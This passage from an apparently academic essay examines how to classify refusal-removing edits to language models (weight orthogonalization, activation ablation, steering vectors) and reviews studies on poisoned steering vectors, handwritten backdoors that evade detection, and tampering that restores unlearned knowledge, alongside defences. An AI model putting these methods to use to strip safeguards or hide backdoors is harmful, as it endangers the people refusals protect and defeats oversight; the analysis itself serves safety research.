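which is 0 for identical directions and about 1.41 for perpendicular ones. In the Llama 3.1 model, the edit had rotated the original direction almost entirely out of the residual stream. In the Gemma 2 model, the similarity stayed at 0.70 or above, so the distance was at most about 0.77. One of the paper's checks missed the Gemma model, although a direct comparison of directions could detect it. The two publishers had used different procedures. The Gemma publisher had found that plain orthogonalization did not match runtime ablation, because that model rescales what its layers write to the residual stream. An inspector who has the original file can therefore tell that someone has changed the weights, but may have trouble telling what kind of change it was.

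Undoing ablation is easy, since it ends when someone stops the program. Orthogonalization deletes information. Rearranging its formula gives

$W = W' + r(r^{T}W)$

so restoring $W$ requires both the direction $r$ and the numbers in $r^{T}W$, one for each column. In the example, those numbers were 2 and 4. An attacker who saved them could reverse the edit, but a victim who has only $W'$ cannot work them out, because many different matrices would give the same $W'$. The victim needs an original copy, which is easy to get if the developer still publishes one.

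These differences do not strictly depend on whether someone edits weights or activations. An operator could build ablation into a server's software and leave it running for years. An attacker could change the weights only in memory, and the change would disappear when the computer reloaded the model file. Activation edits can also spread between users. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) note that people already share ready-made steering vectors online and that common software for running models can load them. A classification based on threat models should therefore depend on where the change is (in a stored file, in memory or in the surrounding software) and whether the person responsible for that system agreed to it.

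### Who is the defender of a downloaded copy?

Someone who downloads an open-weight chat model, orthogonalizes its weights and uses the result at home has arguably attacked nobody. They have not broken into a computer or deceived anyone, and the developer's copy and all others still refuse harmful requests. If the owner of a spam filter lowers its score for "watch" because he collects watches, nobody would call it an attack, even if an intruder would have made the same change to the file. People also have good reasons to edit their own copies, as Arditi and colleagues did to find out how refusal works.

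The best reply is that refusals often protect someone other than the person running the model. A spam filter protects its owner, who is free to give up that protection. But if a chat model refuses to help a man track his former partner, the refusal protects her, and he cannot give up that protection for her. By editing his copy, he removes a safeguard that the developer put there for people like her.

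This reply identifies someone who could lose from the edit, but she is not the defender in the Berkeley games because she did not choose $H$. The developer chose $H$ and may lose little from the edit. The closest match is to treat the developer as a defender who acts for other people and who made its last move when it released the weights.

According to *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against refusal edits, a company that keeps its model on its own servers can still filter inputs, limit how many requests a user sends, monitor use and withdraw access after release. But an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model has practically unlimited time to work on it offline. The only safeguards are then those inside the weights, so the developer has to anticipate everything the attacker might do.

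Some researchers treat the developer as the defender in this situation. *INSEP* proposes making the refusal direction hard to separate from the rest of what the model represents. *Fool's Gold* (2026) assumes that the refusal edit will succeed and aims instead to corrupt the harmful answers that the edited model gives. Both defences have to be in place before release, so they are part of the developer's choice of $H$.

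Whether the home user has attacked anyone therefore depends on what we mean by an attack. He has defeated a safeguard that the developer wanted to keep in place, and researchers who design such safeguards have good reason to call that an attack. But the edit alone hurts nobody, because the harm depends on what he asks the model to do and what he does with the answer. If he only asks his copy about the benefits of yoga, the former partner and everyone else are as safe as before.

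### Copies passed on and machines broken into

The victims are easier to identify when someone passes an edited copy to people who believe it is the original. A small firm might put such a copy behind a public chat window, expecting it to refuse what the developer trained it to refuse. The firm has lost a protection it relied on, without agreeing to the change. It may not notice, because orthogonalization barely lowers most ability scores in ordinary chat models. If the firm lets the model use tools, such as email or a database, the consequences also depend on what those tools allow it to do, as *Weight-Space Backdoors* points out for edited models in general.

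Whether a publisher deceives users about an edit matters more than whether it distributes the edited model. The publishers of the two models in *Detecting Safety Training Modification* advertised them as versions with refusals removed. A person who downloads such a model because they want it to comply is in much the same position as someone who edits their own copy. If someone else posted the same file under the original model's name, the people who downloaded it would be victims.

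An attacker can also alter a model while it runs on another party's machine. Coalson, Woo and colleagues showed in *PRISONBREAK* (2024) that faults induced in a computer's memory can change a language model's safety behaviour. Here the operator is clearly the defender, because it owns and runs the system that the attacker interfered with. This is close to what Barreno and colleagues (2006) called an intrusion, and it would be an intrusion whether the attacker changed the weights, the activations or the software around them.

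### Steering that weakens refusals by accident

The operator may also weaken refusals without meaning to. Companies can use activation steering to change a model's style or format without paying to retrain it, and two studies from 2026 tested whether steering vectors made for these purposes also affect safety.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested six open-weight models from three families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They computed vectors for nine traits, such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, by taking the average difference in activations between answers that expressed a trait and answers that expressed its opposite. They sent the models 100 harmful requests, alone and with two simple prompt attacks, and another language model judged the answers.

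Steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%, although the prompts contained no attack. With a simple attack added, the rate reached 80%. The jump to 42% was much larger than usual. Without a prompt attack, most vectors shifted the rate by less than 15 percentage points, and the average shift for this model across all traits and strengths was 3.3 points. The average shift rose to 20.6 points with one of the simple attacks, a request to begin the answer with a given sentence.

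Some vectors had the opposite effect. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights generally lowered attack success but also made Qwen models refuse more harmless requests. A trait's meaning is therefore a poor guide to how its vector will affect refusals, and the vector's geometry is more informative. Under the attack that asked for a given opening sentence, vectors pointing away from the refusal direction raised attack success and vectors pointing along it lowered attack success in every model except the smallest. In those five models, the alignment explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors, though there were only nine vectors per model.

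Removing the component along the refusal direction from each vector typically reduced the shifts by only 15% to 25%, though it should have eliminated them if that overlap were the whole explanation. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, or that later layers recreate part of the removed component.

In *Steering Externalities* (2026), the operator chooses a steering vector and leaves it in place, and the attacker can send prompts but cannot see or change the steering. Xiong, He and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. They used one vector to reduce refusals of harmless requests and another to make the model answer in JSON, a format that other programs can read.

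The compliance vector raised the attack success rate on Llama-3 8B from 2% to 38.5%, with no attack in the prompts. The JSON vector raised the rate on Llama-2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. Steering also made prompt attacks more effective. An automated method that rewrites harmful requests succeeded 77% of the time against the original Llama-2 model, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering.

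Both vectors had the effect the operator wanted. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON answers from Llama-2 7B from 61% to 74%. But the compliance vector is a weak example of an accident. Xiong and colleagues computed it from the difference between refusing and compliant answers to harmless instructions, then steered away from refusal, so it is not very surprising that the model also refused fewer harmful requests. The JSON result is better evidence, because producing valid JSON has nothing to do with refusal. The team recommends testing the steered model, rather than just the original, against attacks before release.

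An operator who weakens refusals in this way has made a mistake but has not attacked anyone. All the definitions of causative and exploratory attacks describe an attacker, and there isn't one when the operator adds the vector. Xiong and colleagues treat the original weights and the vector together as the system under attack, so someone who later exploits the weakness with a jailbreak prompt is an ordinary exploratory attacker. In the third game, the operator would control the editing procedure $A_M$. If an intruder added the same vector to the same server, the model would behave identically, but the intruder would control $A_M$.

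### When the vector comes from someone else

An operator who gets a vector from another person may not know how that person made it. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) computed a vector from the change in a model's activations after fine-tuning on insecure code. Adding it to the original Qwen3.5 27B model led to harmful answers in all sixteen categories of request they tested, most of which had nothing to do with code. An operator is unlikely to create such a vector by accident but might download one.

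Someone can also corrupt a vector deliberately. Aidakhmetov and colleagues did this by altering the example texts from which a user computes it. They tested vectors for ordinary purposes, such as answering in Spanish, on two models. Most of the corrupted vectors still had their intended effect, but the steered models gave harmful answers to between 20% and 55% of harmful requests. The attack leaves the weights unchanged, so an audit of the weights would not detect it.

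How this attack is classified depends on what the user downloads. If he downloads the texts and computes the vector himself, he has chosen a method and the attacker has supplied the data for it. This has the structure of the causative game, even though nobody trains the language model. The team also describes its attack as data poisoning. The attack would meet the 2010 definition if $H$ includes the calculation of the vector and $f$ is the steered model. If the user loads a finished vector, he runs no method on the attacker's data. His position is then much like that of the firm that downloads an edited model.

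### The verdicts side by side

The table below shows how each definition classifies the four main cases. In the first three rows, someone orthogonalizes the weights. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through something the victim gets from a supplier.

| Case | Strict 2010 definitions | By effect on $f$ | By timing | By direct change to the model | By place and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
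| Someone edits a downloaded copy for their own use | Neither | Causative | Exploratory | Third category | Removal of a safeguard from one's own copy |
| Someone passes an edited copy to users who do not know | Neither | Causative | Exploratory | Third category | Supply-chain attack on the users |
| Someone alters a model on another party's machine | Neither | Causative | Exploratory | Third category | Intrusion into the operator's system |
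| An operator's steering vector weakens refusals unintentionally | No attacker | No attacker | No attacker | No attacker | Operator's mistake |

The strongest evidence for classifying edits by where and on whose system they are made is that this separates the first three cases, which differ considerably in who is affected and what those people can do about it. Each of the other definitions gives the same answer for all three.

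But we can learn little about how the attacker works from the labels in the last column. Hong and colleagues' dishonest supplier carries out a supply-chain attack on the customer whether he creates his backdoor with poisoned training data or writes it into the weights by hand, but only the first method is causative under the 2010 definition. The kind of influence the attacker had therefore can't be inferred from whose system was affected, or vice versa.

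### One function with two labels

The view can label ablation and orthogonalization differently even when they produce exactly the same function. This is a fault if the label is meant to describe the model's behaviour or its weakness. Listing the two as separate weaknesses would count one weakness twice. A training method that made the model resist one form would also make it resist the other. Yamaguchi and colleagues were therefore right to use the two interchangeably when they measured compliance.

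The two labels are useful for questions about access and responsibility. A company that lets customers supply steering vectors but not replace the model file is exposed to edits to activations but not to weights. The remedies also differ, even when both edited models give the same answers. A person who receives a bad model file needs a good copy, while one whose server runs an ablation program needs to find and remove it.

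The influence axis gives different labels to some attacks with the same result, such as those of the two watch sellers. But that does not justify calling orthogonalization causative because it lasts and ablation exploratory because it happens at run time. A lasting change need not involve training data, and an operator can make ablation last by building it into the server. The two edits do have different threat models, but that difference does not match the one between the two Berkeley categories.

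If the influence axis depended on ownership and consent, an edit's category could also change while the model stayed the same. Suppose someone openly publishes an orthogonalized model, and a year later another person reposts the file under the original model's name. The weights are identical, but people who download the repost are deceived, so the edit would change category even though the editor did nothing more to the model. Ownership and consent therefore work better as a separate axis alongside influence than as a replacement for it.

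## Whether direct edits differ in kind from training and prompting

Ownership and consent may belong on a separate axis, but that doesn't settle what kind of influence a direct edit gives an attacker. The argument for a third category assumes that someone who edits a model neither trains nor queries it, which is false if taken literally.

### What finding the direction involves

To find a refusal direction, an attacker has to query the model with harmful and harmless instructions, even if he uses his own copy and the defender never notices. The search also slightly resembles training. Arditi and colleagues calculated their candidate directions from one set of instructions and compared them on another, much as researchers usually fit a classifier on one set of examples and choose between versions on another.

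With the 2024 method, the attacker takes no gradient steps on the model's weights, needs no examples of harmful answers, and sends no crafted input when he uses the edited model. None of these features is unique to direct edits.

Gradients are a poor basis for separating these methods because some prompt attacks use them too. GCG, for example, uses gradients to choose which words to add to a request. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients to search for a refusal direction. A handwritten prompt involves no gradients. Fine-tuning differs from these attacks because it uses gradients to change the model's weights.

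Unlike the usual way of fine-tuning refusals away, the edit uses no harmful answers. But as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken a model's safeguards. The edit also works without a crafted prompt, but so does fine-tuning, since people can send ordinary requests to a fine-tuned model. Only the combination of these two features distinguishes direct edits from other methods, so it is less obvious that they differ in kind.

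### Weight updates as activation shifts

A recent mathematical result seems to bring editing and training closer together. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked when a change to a model's activations can do the work of fine-tuning. Their argument is easiest to follow for a plain MLP, which multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W_1$, applies a fixed curve $\phi$ to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W_2$:

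$y = W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$

Suppose that fine-tuning changes the two matrices by small amounts, $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$. The output then changes by approximately

$W_2\left[\phi'(W_1 h) \odot (\Delta W_1 h)\right] + \Delta W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the curve and $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. If someone leaves the weights alone and shifts the input by a small amount $\Delta h$, the output changes by approximately

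$W_2\left[\phi'(W_1 h) \odot (W_1 \Delta h)\right]$

This equals the first part of the fine-tuning effect when $W_1 \Delta h = \Delta W_1 h$. It doesn't reproduce the second part, which comes from changing $W_2$, but a shift applied after the MLP can. Adila and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the gated MLPs in most current models, which have a third matrix.

The equivalence requires both changes to be small, because the approximation ignores terms that grow with the square of the change. It also requires the shift to depend on the input, since $\Delta W_1 h$ varies with $h$, so adding one fixed vector is generally not enough. Ablation's shift does depend on the input, but it may not be small, because ablation removes the whole component along the refusal direction, however large that is. The separate proof that ablation and weight orthogonalization match exactly doesn't use this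 approximation.

Adila and colleagues also show that fine-tuning and steering can each make changes that the other cannot. A transformer adds the MLP's output, $F(x)$, to a stream that already holds $x$, so the result is $x + F(x)$. Let $x$ be a single number, and let $F(x)$ equal $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning the MLP's output matrix changes the result to $x + aF(x)$ for some factor $a$, while steering after the MLP changes it to $b(x + F(x))$ for some factor $b$.

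| Change | Result for $x = 1$ | Result for $x = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 |
| Fine-tuning | $1 + a$ | −1 |
| Steering | $2b$ | $-b$ |
| Both | $b(1 + a)$ | $-b$ |

Fine-tuning can produce the results 4 and −1, with $a = 3$. Steering can't, because the first result would need $b = 2$ and the second $b = 1$. Steering can produce 4 and −2, with $b = 2$, but fine-tuning can't, because it leaves the second result at −1. Producing 4 and −3 requires both fine-tuning and steering.

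The proposition is about what an attacker can do at one point in a model with its other parts fixed, and it doesn't show that steering can do things no change to the weights could. It is therefore consistent with the finding that ablation and orthogonalization can be identical. If $x$ lies along the refusal direction, ablation sets $b$ to 0, and both results become 0. Fine-tuning can't do this in the example, which allows only one matrix to change. A full orthogonalization also edits everything that wrote $x$ to the stream earlier, so $x$ is already 0 by the time this MLP runs.

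Whether a change is made to weights or to activations is also a separate question from how someone works it out. Adila and colleagues use "steering" to mean a small added module that they train with gradients. On six tests, its accuracy was on average within 0.2% to 0.9% of that from fine-tuning the whole model, although they trained only 0.04% as many values as the model has parameters. Gradient training can therefore produce a change to activations, just as simple arithmetic can produce a change to weights.

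On the question of how someone works out a change, training and editing can be very close. One gradient step on a matrix has the form

$W' = W - \eta G$

where $G$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Orthogonalization is $W' = W - r(r^{T}W)$. Both subtract one calculated matrix from $W$. The gradient comes from the model's errors on some examples, and $r$ comes from averages of its activations on others. Training normally repeats the step many times, but it can stop after one.

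### A prompt that suppresses the refusal direction

Edits also have something in common with prompts. Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix, a string of apparently meaningless text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. They ran 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B three times: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Each time, they measured how closely the activations at the last token aligned with the refusal direction.

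The alignment was high for the instructions alone and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix it fell sharply, to about the level of harmless instructions. The results with random suffixes show that the drop didn't come merely from making the prompt longer.

The team then looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. These heads normally drew mainly on the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix was present, they drew on the suffix instead and wrote much less along the refusal direction. So the suffix reduces the refusal signal the model produces, while ablation deletes that signal wherever it appears.

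Arditi and colleagues point out that this evidence comes from one suffix on one small model. They also note that it contrasts with an earlier finding by Zou and others that adversarial suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be right if harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, as Zhao and colleagues later found. The suffix would then suppress only the refusal and leave the representation of harmfulness intact.

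Prompts and edits could still belong to different categories even if every jailbreak prompt worked by suppressing the refusal direction, because the influence axis classifies attackers by what they can affect. For example, a spammer who replaces "watch" with a rarer word and an intruder who lowers the filter's score for "watch" both succeed by lowering the message's total score, but only the intruder changes the filter.

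### Rewriting a prompt as an edit

Two groups have described prompting itself as a kind of edit. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a model's activations on the same reply with and without an instruction in the prompt, such as one to be sycophantic, and treated the difference as the shift the instruction had caused. Such a difference can be computed for any prompt.

The shifts were large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas most steering methods add the same vector at the same strength throughout. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a replacement that keeps one direction $z$ but calculates a new strength for each token from its activations $x$:

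$x' = x + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)\,z$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and training determines $w$, $b$ and $z$. The replacement outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared well with prompting on two of them. But the assumption of a single direction did not hold for some instructions.

Ablation has nearly the same form, with a strength of $-(r \cdot x)$ at each token. In this respect ablation resembles a prompt more than adding a fixed vector does, even though adding a vector looks more like supplying an extra input. But Heyman and Vandeputte did not study removing refusals, so they have not shown that a jailbreak prompt produces the same shift as ablation.

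A prompt can also be rewritten as a change to the weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a modified model without the prompt can compute exactly what the original computes with it. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by a single weight of 2, and the input for a certain token is 3 without the prompt and 6 with it. The prompt raises the output from 6 to 12. Changing the weight to 4 gives the same output of 12 without the prompt.

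For the next token, the input might be 2 without the prompt and 5 with it. With the prompt, the original weight of 2 gives 10, so the modified model needs a weight of 5 to produce the same result without it. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore have to recalculate the weights for every token. When they did this in versions of Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters, the modified models' predictions almost perfectly matched those of the originals. The proof also requires that certain intermediate values are not exactly zero.

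In a real model, many different weight changes have the same effect on one token. Goldwaser and colleagues used rank-one changes, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. The matrix that orthogonalization subtracts is also rank-one. *Learning without training* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, gives a formula for all the rank-one changes that would reproduce a prompt's effect on one token. There are infinitely many, and the prompt does not make any particular one of them.

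Every prompt is equivalent to some weight change, so the category of attacks on the weights would be useless if it included everything equivalent to a weight change. Orthogonalization differs from a prompt rewritten as a weight change because a single change works for every token of every text, and because someone actually writes that change into the model.

### What prompts cannot reproduce

The translation doesn't work in the other direction, because Mishra and colleagues showed that almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered state. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context length, so there are only finitely many prompts, and together they produce only finitely many points in the space of activations. Adding a vector moves the activations to another point, and the probability that this point exactly matches one produced by a prompt is zero.

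Researchers calculate steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors aren't random, but Mishra and colleagues show that the result still holds for vectors that are differences between average activations. An attacker could design a vector that reaches a prompt's state at one token, but the states would almost surely differ at the next token.

The theorems cover adding a vector, not ablation, though a similar argument may well apply to ablation. They concern only exact matches, so they don't settle whether a prompt could come close, and they don't account for rounding in computer arithmetic.

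Mishra and colleagues gave Llama-3.2 1B prompts with up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests, followed by a new harmful request. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. Yet its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been without any examples. The team concludes that prompting and steering reach a similar result by different means.

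This is compatible with what Arditi and colleagues found about suffixes. Mishra and colleagues measured the distance between activations in all dimensions at once. A long series of examples changes a model's activations in many ways, so the total distance could grow while the component along the refusal direction shrank. Measuring that component in the same experiment would show whether it shrank.

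A model that resisted a prompt attack but not steering is better evidence of a practical difference. Mishra and colleagues used 572 harmful requests to compare steering with a simple prompt attack that forces the reply to begin with a particular word. On Llama-3 8B, the prompt attack succeeded 92.8% of the time and steering 99.0%. On a version trained to keep refusing when its activations are disturbed, the prompt attack never worked, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time.

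So success with one method doesn't guarantee success with the other. But the forced opening is only one of many prompt attacks, and another might have worked. The team also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so the successes may include replies that were harmless or made no sense.

### Do the same models resist both kinds of attack?

If prompts and tampering exploit the same weaknesses, a model that resists one should tend to resist the other. Che and colleagues ran the largest test of this. They applied eight methods of unlearning to Llama-3 8B, training it further to make it lose biology knowledge that could help someone cause harm. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by another team, for a total of 65 models.

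They then used five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks to try to bring the knowledge back. Two of the prompt attacks used gradients, two used automated searches without gradients, and one was handwritten. The tampering attacks were the three kinds of fine-tuning and three other changes described earlier. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice test of the knowledge for the original model and the best version from four of the methods.

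| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering recovered much more than prompting did, except with the method designed to resist tampering, and that method left the model barely fluent. Fine-tuning was especially effective. Che and colleagues say that it could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps, although some of the runs they list took 25 or 50. A single step on harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

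Che and colleagues recorded how much each of the 11 attacks raised each model's score, giving more weight to models that had lost the knowledge without losing general ability. They then used principal component analysis to find a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences in these results. Three quantities explained 89% of the variation, which they take as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

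Grouping the attacks by which models they worked on did not neatly separate prompts from tampering. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text behaved like the prompt attacks that use no gradients. The two forms of fine-tuning on biology papers were separate from all the other attacks, and were less similar to each other than the prompt attacks were to the attack on activations.

Individual prompt attacks, however, correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97), while tampering attacks generally had weaker correlations, both with one another and with prompt attacks. The team suggests that tampering attacks test a model's weaknesses through different mechanisms. Still, four of them (embedding attacks, activation attacks, pruning and harmless fine-tuning) tended to do better on the models where the best prompt attack did better.

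Fine-tuning on biology papers also gave a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. The stronger of its two forms did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute supplied another prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that on 60 models. Adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of the worst a prompt attack could do, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison.

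These findings are compatible with a shared mechanism but don't establish one. Some models had unlearned less thoroughly than others, and those would tend to be vulnerable to every attack, even if the attacks worked in different ways. The 65 models are also less varied than 65 separately trained models would be, because they all come from one original and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs.

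The team repeated the experiment with refusals, which are closer to the subject here, but with only nine models. Three quantities explained 96% of the variation. Tampering had no clear correlation with the five prompt attacks, though a real one would be easy to miss with so few models. Tampering did correlate with a private prompt attack that works over several turns of conversation.

Neither experiment tested ablating a refusal direction, which targets refusal and needs no gradients. The closest attacks were activation perturbation and pruning, but neither is very close. Che and colleagues used gradients to find the perturbation and limited its size. Pruning needed no gradients, but it removed the weights that seemed least important rather than targeting a particular behaviour. Adding ablation to the same tests would show whether it works on the same models as prompts do, the same models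 as fine-tuning does, or neither, which can't be inferred from the existing results.

### Kind or degree

Two attacks differ in degree if more effort or a larger amount of one would be equivalent to the other, and in kind if not. By this test, whether direct edits differ in kind from training depends on the type of training.

When an attacker fine-tunes his own copy of a model, this seems to differ only in degree from orthogonalizing its weights. He writes the new weights himself in both cases, and a single gradient step is hardly more complicated than subtracting a direction. The methods would differ in kind if one could produce behaviour that the other couldn't under any settings. Adila and colleagues don't show this, because they restrict fine-tuning to one matrix at a time.

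Poisoning is different. More poisoned data gives an attacker more influence over the defender's training, but it never lets him write the weights himself.

Prompting also differs in kind from editing in the access it requires, because no prompt lets its author overwrite the weights or activations directly. It is less clear whether the two differ in what they can make a model do. If a patient attacker could always find prompts that drew the same answers from the original model, editing would just take less effort. If a model kept refusing under a wide range of strong prompt attacks but complied after ablation, that would be good evidence of a difference in kind. The model that resisted the forced opening is a first hint of this, but it was tested against only one such attack.

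The third category should therefore rest on the premise that the attacker changes the model without going through the defender's training or the model's ordinary input. This is true of both orthogonalization and ablation, however the attacker found the direction. It is also true of fine-tuning that the attacker runs on his own copy, so the premise better supports a category for attacks on the model itself than one only for edits made without gradients.

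## Whether the category tells a defender what to do

Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley classified attacks in order to stop them. They describe security analysis as a continual process of identifying classes of attack, finding out how well a system withstands each, and strengthening the system. Their 2010 paper lists some defences for exploratory attacks and others for causative ones. If direct edits belong in one of these classes, that class's defences should hinder them, or at least help a defender find one that would.

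A classification can be right even if a defence fails, just as doctors can identify diseases they can't cure. But if a whole list of defences fails for the same reason, the classification probably leaves out something important about the attack.

### Keeping the classifier secret

An exploratory attacker needs to find inputs that $f$ misjudges. Many defences against him limit what he can learn about $f$ or make that knowledge less useful.

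The defender can keep the training data secret, which makes it harder for an attacker to work out what the filter learned from the data. Barreno and colleagues admit that complete secrecy is rarely practical. Secrecy is also pointless against an attacker who already has $f$, because he can inspect the trained model directly and find the refusal direction with instructions he writes himself.

The defender can also choose features (the properties of a message that the filter looks at) that are hard to disguise or guess. One spam filter in the 2010 survey matches words inexactly, so a misspelled spam word still counts. The intrusion detector Anagram checks randomly chosen parts of each network packet, so an attacker has to make every part look normal. Neither measure affects someone who sends ordinary requests to a model he has edited. And if the model made random choices like Anagram's, he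 could read them or fix them in advance.

Other defences limit what an attacker can learn by probing. The defender can stop sending bounce messages, which a spammer can use to learn what got through, or send false ones. He can also make the filter's decisions partly random, so that the attacker needs more test messages to learn the same amount. But someone with his own copy of a model can query it as often as he likes without the defender noticing, and the defender cannot falsify the replies.

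One defence against exploratory attacks also suggests a way to defend against ablation. Barreno and colleagues describe a classifier by Globerson and Roweis that anticipates feature deletion, in which an attacker removes the most indicative words from a message. The classifier is trained to depend less on any few features, so it still works when some are missing. Ablation also deletes an indicative feature, but from the model's activations rather than the message. One of the main defences against refusal edits is based on the same idea of spreading the decision over more features. This similarity gives some support to the exploratory view, but it concerns how refusal fails, not what the attacker can reach.

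Secrecy does prevent direct edits if it covers the weights. An attacker who can't obtain or change the weights, or access the software that runs them, can't measure or remove the refusal direction. But this is ordinary access control, which would also stop him from replacing the whole model file.

### Protecting the training

Barreno and colleagues propose Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) as a defence against causative attacks. To check a new message, the defender trains one classifier without it and another with it, then tests both on messages with known labels. If the second makes substantially more errors, the defender leaves the message out of the training data. The defender sets this threshold by repeating the comparison on several samples and measuring how much ordinary messages change the results.

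When someone edits a finished model, there is no suspicious message for RONI to examine. A defender could adapt the idea by testing a delivered model against a trusted copy, although a defender who has a trusted copy could use that instead. The edit barely changes most scores on general ability tests, so those tests would probably miss it, and the defender would have to include harmful requests.

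Another approach, from robust statistics, is to choose a learning procedure whose result a minority of bad data can't move very far. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and so is the median (the middle value). If an attacker changes the 5 to 500, the average rises to 102 but the median stays at 3. A procedure's breakdown point is the share of bad data an attacker needs to move the result as far as he likes, and it is much higher for the median than for the average. But an attacker who can write to the file where the defender stores the result can replace it with any number, whichever method the defender used.

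The third approach combines the predictions of several classifiers, called experts, and gives more weight to those with better records, so an attack must work against the whole set. In certain versions of this game, the combined classifier does almost as well in the long run as the best expert, even though nobody knows in advance which expert that will be.

This can help against direct edits if the experts run in different places. If an intruder edits one expert, its record gets worse and it loses influence. A chat service that checks its model's answers with a separate filter on another machine has some of the same protection. But if all the experts and their weightings are in one file, the intruder can change them all at once.

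Calling direct edits causative would therefore lead a defender to inspect and protect training data that nobody has touched. The one useful measure works because the attacker can't reach every part of the system, and it would help just as much if the experts were handwritten rules.

### Handwritten backdoors against defences for poisoning

Hong and colleagues wrote backdoors into image classifiers by hand, then tested them against defences that other researchers had built for poisoned models. Defences that clean the training data or limit its influence during training were irrelevant, because the attack comes afterwards. The team therefore concentrated on methods that inspect or repair a finished model.

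Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for detecting backdoors, searches for a small pattern that makes a model give the same answer for almost any image. With a larger trigger, the handwritten backdoors still worked more than 98% of the time, and the method flagged at most 10% of them. With a smaller trigger, the attacker could avoid detection altogether if they accepted a 93% success rate. The method failed partly because it assumed a small trigger, and someone who poisons data can also choose a larger one. These results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the method failed because it assumed poisoning.

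The repairs had mixed results. Further training on clean images reduced the success of the handwritten backdoors by about 11%, compared with up to 16% for poisoned ones. After fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean images, the handwritten backdoors still worked at least 81% of the time. They survived fine-pruning better than the poisoned ones on one dataset (by 9 to 27 percentage points) and worse on another (by 5 to 17).

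The clearest difference came from a test that measures the curvature of the training loss around the model's final weights. In a poisoned model, clean images and images with the trigger both give large values, because the model learned both in training. In the handwritten models, the values for images with the trigger were 1.5 to 100 times smaller than for clean images, so the test failed. The test is impractical because it assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. But the result is good evidence that how a backdoor gets into the weights can matter to a defender, even when two backdoors do the same thing. A classification based only on the effect on $f$ does not capture this difference.

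Hong and colleagues doubt that any single defence can catch every backdoor, although they think some defence exists for each backdoored model. They suggest asking the supplier to prove that he trained the model as the customer specified. Certain cryptographic proofs let a customer check the result of a calculation without repeating it. Applying them to training is difficult, partly because hardware doesn't carry out the arithmetic in exactly the same way each time.

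In the terms of the Berkeley games, such a proof would establish that $f = H(X)$. It would rule out a later edit by the supplier, but it would not show whether someone had poisoned $X$. Screening the data can help detect poisoning but not a later edit.

### Which defences can see the attack

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* makes a more general argument about attacks that waste a model's computing time. The survey separates an attack's bottleneck (the part of the computation that takes longer) from its delivery channel (how the attacker causes the delay). For example, an attacker can make a language model write far too much with a crafted prompt, poisoned training data or a few flipped bits in the weights.

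The survey argues that the delivery channel determines which defences can detect an attack, and the bottleneck determines which controls can limit it. A program that inspects prompts may detect a strange one, but it can't detect a change to the weights. A limit on answer length works in all three cases because it depends only on how much the model has written.

Much of this also applies to refusal. Someone using an edited model can ask for what they want in plain words, so a program that looks for jailbreak tricks will find none. A filter that checks the answers could catch harmful text whether it came from a jailbreak, poisoned training or an edit. But such a filter is less reliable than a length limit because it has to recognise harmful text rather than just count, and an attacker can look for harmful text that it misses. According to the survey, one attack got past detectors of wasteful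 prompts at least 98.4% of the time.

The argument supports treating the model as a separate channel, since finding an edit requires inspecting the model. It also gives the causative view some support. The survey lists poisoned training and weight tampering as separate channels but discusses them together as "persistent delivery", because both last and neither leaves anything odd in the input, so someone who can see only the prompts cannot tell them apart.

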